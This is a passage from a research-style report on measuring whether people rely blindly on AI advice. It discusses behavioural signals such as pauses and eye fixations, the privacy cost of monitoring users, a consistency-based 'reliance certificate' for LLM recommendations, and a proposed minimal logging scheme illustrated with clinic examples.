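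The same logged behavior can mean opposite things in different tasks. In the survival quiz that Liu and colleagues used, one of the patterns linked to overreliance began with a long pause. In the programming study, people were not typing for 62% of the time on tasks where they fixed the silent defect, compared with 43% on tasks where they missed it. Eye movements were equally hard to interpret. Across all participants, people made fewer eye fixations per minute on tasks where they fixed the defect. But the 16 people who fixed one silent defect and missed the other made more fixations per minute on the task where they succeeded.

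People's reliance on the same advisor can also vary. *Stuck on Suggestions* found that pathologists gave AI advice an average weight of 0.54 under time pressure and 0.48 without it. In the programming study, people fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, but the difference suggests that a visible failure may keep users alert only briefly.

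Finally, users who know that their checking is being measured may pretend to check. They can open a source in a second and leave it open without reading it. The evidence that users would do this is indirect. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that human reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test, so tests probably overstate how many problems reviewers catch in ordinary work. Liu and colleagues asked people to think aloud in pilot sessions, but unsupervised participants stopped talking and supervised ones found the task more demanding.

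People can also check sincerely without finding anything. Dissanayake and colleagues report that participants often ran generic checks that could not expose the defect. In 79% of the tasks where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. A detector that counted checks would have classified some of this activity as good oversight. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high rate of corrections does not prove good oversight, and recommends also reviewing individual cases.

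### The privacy cost

A detector must monitor every user to find the few who accept advice blindly. In the opening example, it records 100 acceptances to find 8 blind ones, and wrongly flags 18 others. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) argues that even extremely accurate mass surveillance produces many false positives, which threaten people's rights to privacy, data protection and an effective legal remedy.

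Liu and colleagues used a browser extension to log how much text participants typed and pasted, and they also read what participants had asked the chatbot. In a clinic, such questions could contain patients' medical details. A log of individual keystrokes could also contain passwords and any sentences people deleted before sending.

Much of this information may not be worth collecting. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded screens, keystrokes, cursor movements, first-person video, gaze, heart activity and breathing. Typing speed, deletions, cursor movements, heart activity and breathing did not distinguish the tasks where people fixed a silent defect from those where they missed it, and gaze was unreliable. Time on the task and the share of time without typing were more informative, and measuring them requires timestamps but not the content of what people typed.

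### When nobody knows the right answer

Seeded errors and recorded outcomes help only if someone can tell good advice from bad. Many recommendations, such as which of two good candidates to hire, have no agreed right answer. Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose a "reliance certificate" for such cases. It tests whether a language model keeps making the same recommendation when the question changes. For example, suppose the model recommends a laptop over a tablet for college students:

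| Test | Example | Rating if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Ask the same question ten more times | No warrant |
| Rewording | Reverse the options, or ask which is worse | No warrant |
| Added detail | Ask about engineering students | Conditional warrant |
| Wider or related contexts | Ask about high-school students | Basic warrant |

A recommendation's rating depends on which of the four tests it fails first, and if it passes all four, it gets "strong warrant". Users can see from the rating what they need to look into. For example, "conditional warrant" means they need to find out which details apply to their own case.

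Vardi and Sedoc tested the certificate on 100 everyday questions with seven models. They also tested it with six models on 40 questions whose expected ratings experts had set or reviewed beforehand. On these 40, the certificate's average rating rose with the expected rating, and the trend was statistically clear for five of the six models. The certificate matched the expected rating exactly on 30% to 60% of these questions, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance.

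On the 100 everyday questions, higher ratings tended to go with more agreement among people who answered independently. The correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 and were statistically clear for six of the seven models. The test of wider contexts did not clearly improve the results for any model, perhaps because few recommendations reached that stage and failed it. The certificate measures something different from a model's stated confidence. Two models were 100% confident about whether a musician should sell out a small venue or partly fill a large one, but changed their recommendations when the researchers repeated or reworded the question.

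But consistency does not guarantee correctness, and people who agree can share a mistake. Vardi and Sedoc acknowledge that a "stubborn" model could earn strong warrant for everything it recommends. They treat the certificate as one consideration among several, because a rating that is enough for a low-stakes, reversible decision may not be enough for an important one.

The certificate also rates only the advice, not the user's reasons for following it. A manager who approves a recommendation unread gets the same certificate as one who has studied both candidates. An organisation could learn more by showing the certificates to users at random and checking whether weak ratings make them less likely to accept, since blind followers would accept just as often. Vardi and Sedoc leave it to future research to work out how people should use the certificates.

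### When more records of actions do not help

Recording more actions cannot reveal a person's reasons if different reasons lead to the same actions. *The Delegation Blind Spot* (Gupta, 2026) describes two customers whose AI agents book the same hotel, one because it is quiet and the other because it is close to a meeting. The two bookings look identical, so the booking company can't tell from them whether to invest in soundproofing or transport.

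Gupta had two language models choose products for simulated customers with four kinds of preferences, then tried to work out from the models' choices which of two investments would benefit the customers more. After 4,800 requests, all 36 comparisons were still unresolved. A program that always chose the best product for each customer also left every comparison unresolved, so bad choices by the models don't fully explain the result.

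In a follow-up, Gupta asked the models to report each customer's most important preference. These short reports resolved three of nine comparisons for each model, while the same number of recorded choices resolved none. Reading the preference directly from the customer's file, without a model, resolved seven of the nine. In separate simulations where choices were very weakly related to preferences, even 5,120 observations were not enough.

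Acceptance logs have the same problem, because a thousand more entries marked "accepted" may show nothing about why people accepted. It could help to briefly ask receivers whether they checked the case, relied on the advisor's record or had already reached the same view. However, Gupta's customers were simulated and their stated preferences were true by design, whereas real people may misremember their reasons or pick whichever answer sounds most responsible. Gupta recommends labelling what someone stated separately from what the system observed or inferred, which would also let an analyst compare the two. For example, if a physician reports checking the chart but never opened it, the stated reason is doubtful.

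### A minimal log

A log can therefore be much smaller than a full recording of the screen and keyboard, provided that it includes some deliberate comparisons. Six fields cover most of what an analyst needs:

| Field | What to record | Which histories it can help to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| First judgment, on a random sample | The receiver's answer before seeing the advice | Coincidental agreement, if the receiver then switches to the advice |
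| Random withholding | Whether the system hid its recommendation, and what it was | Coincidental agreement as the full explanation of a group's match rate |
| Information shown | The advice, its evidence, the advisor's track record, the wording and any preselected button | Spurious acceptance, if randomly changing the wording or layout makes no difference; grounded reliance, if the receiver had no evidence from any source |
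| Checks made | Which source, chart or test the receiver used, and a one-line reason | Blind acceptance, if the check could have exposed a fault and led to a refusal |
| Final action | Whether the receiver accepted, changed or refused the advice | None alone, but every comparison needs it |
| Outcome | What happened, and any fault that reviewers later found in the advice | Blind acceptance, if people follow faulty advice less often |

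It is easy to forget to record what the receiver saw. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an approval may record only that someone clicked, when the click could not have changed the action that followed. It recommends checking that reviewers receive the evidence they need and that a refusal stops the action.

The fields are most useful in combination. Suppose two clinics each hide a tenth of their advisor's recommendations at random, and experts later judge that 90% of all the recommendations were sound. Reviewing the advice itself avoids the problem of selective labels, because the experts can grade a recommendation whether or not the physician followed it. The formula for withheld advice then gives a separate reliance level for sound and faulty recommendations:

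| | Match when hidden | Match when shown | Reliance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sound advice | 60% | 84% | 0.6 |
| Clinic A, faulty advice | 20% | 68% | 0.6 |
| Clinic B, sound advice | 60% | 88% | 0.7 |
| Clinic B, faulty advice | 20% | 28% | 0.1 |

When the advice is visible, physicians at both clinics match about 82% of it, so the acceptance rate would not distinguish them. But physicians at clinic A are as likely to follow faulty advice as sound advice, while those at clinic B follow advice mostly when it is sound.

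This comparison needs a lot of data because faulty advice is rare. A clinic that handled 1,000 recommendations would have only about ten that were both faulty and hidden. With 10,000 it would have about a hundred, enough to estimate the 20% match rate to within about 8 percentage points.

The physicians at clinic A may still be deferring to the advisor because of its good record. To find out, the clinic could also log when it tells them about a change in the advisor's accuracy, and check whether they follow the advice less after hearing that its accuracy has dropped.
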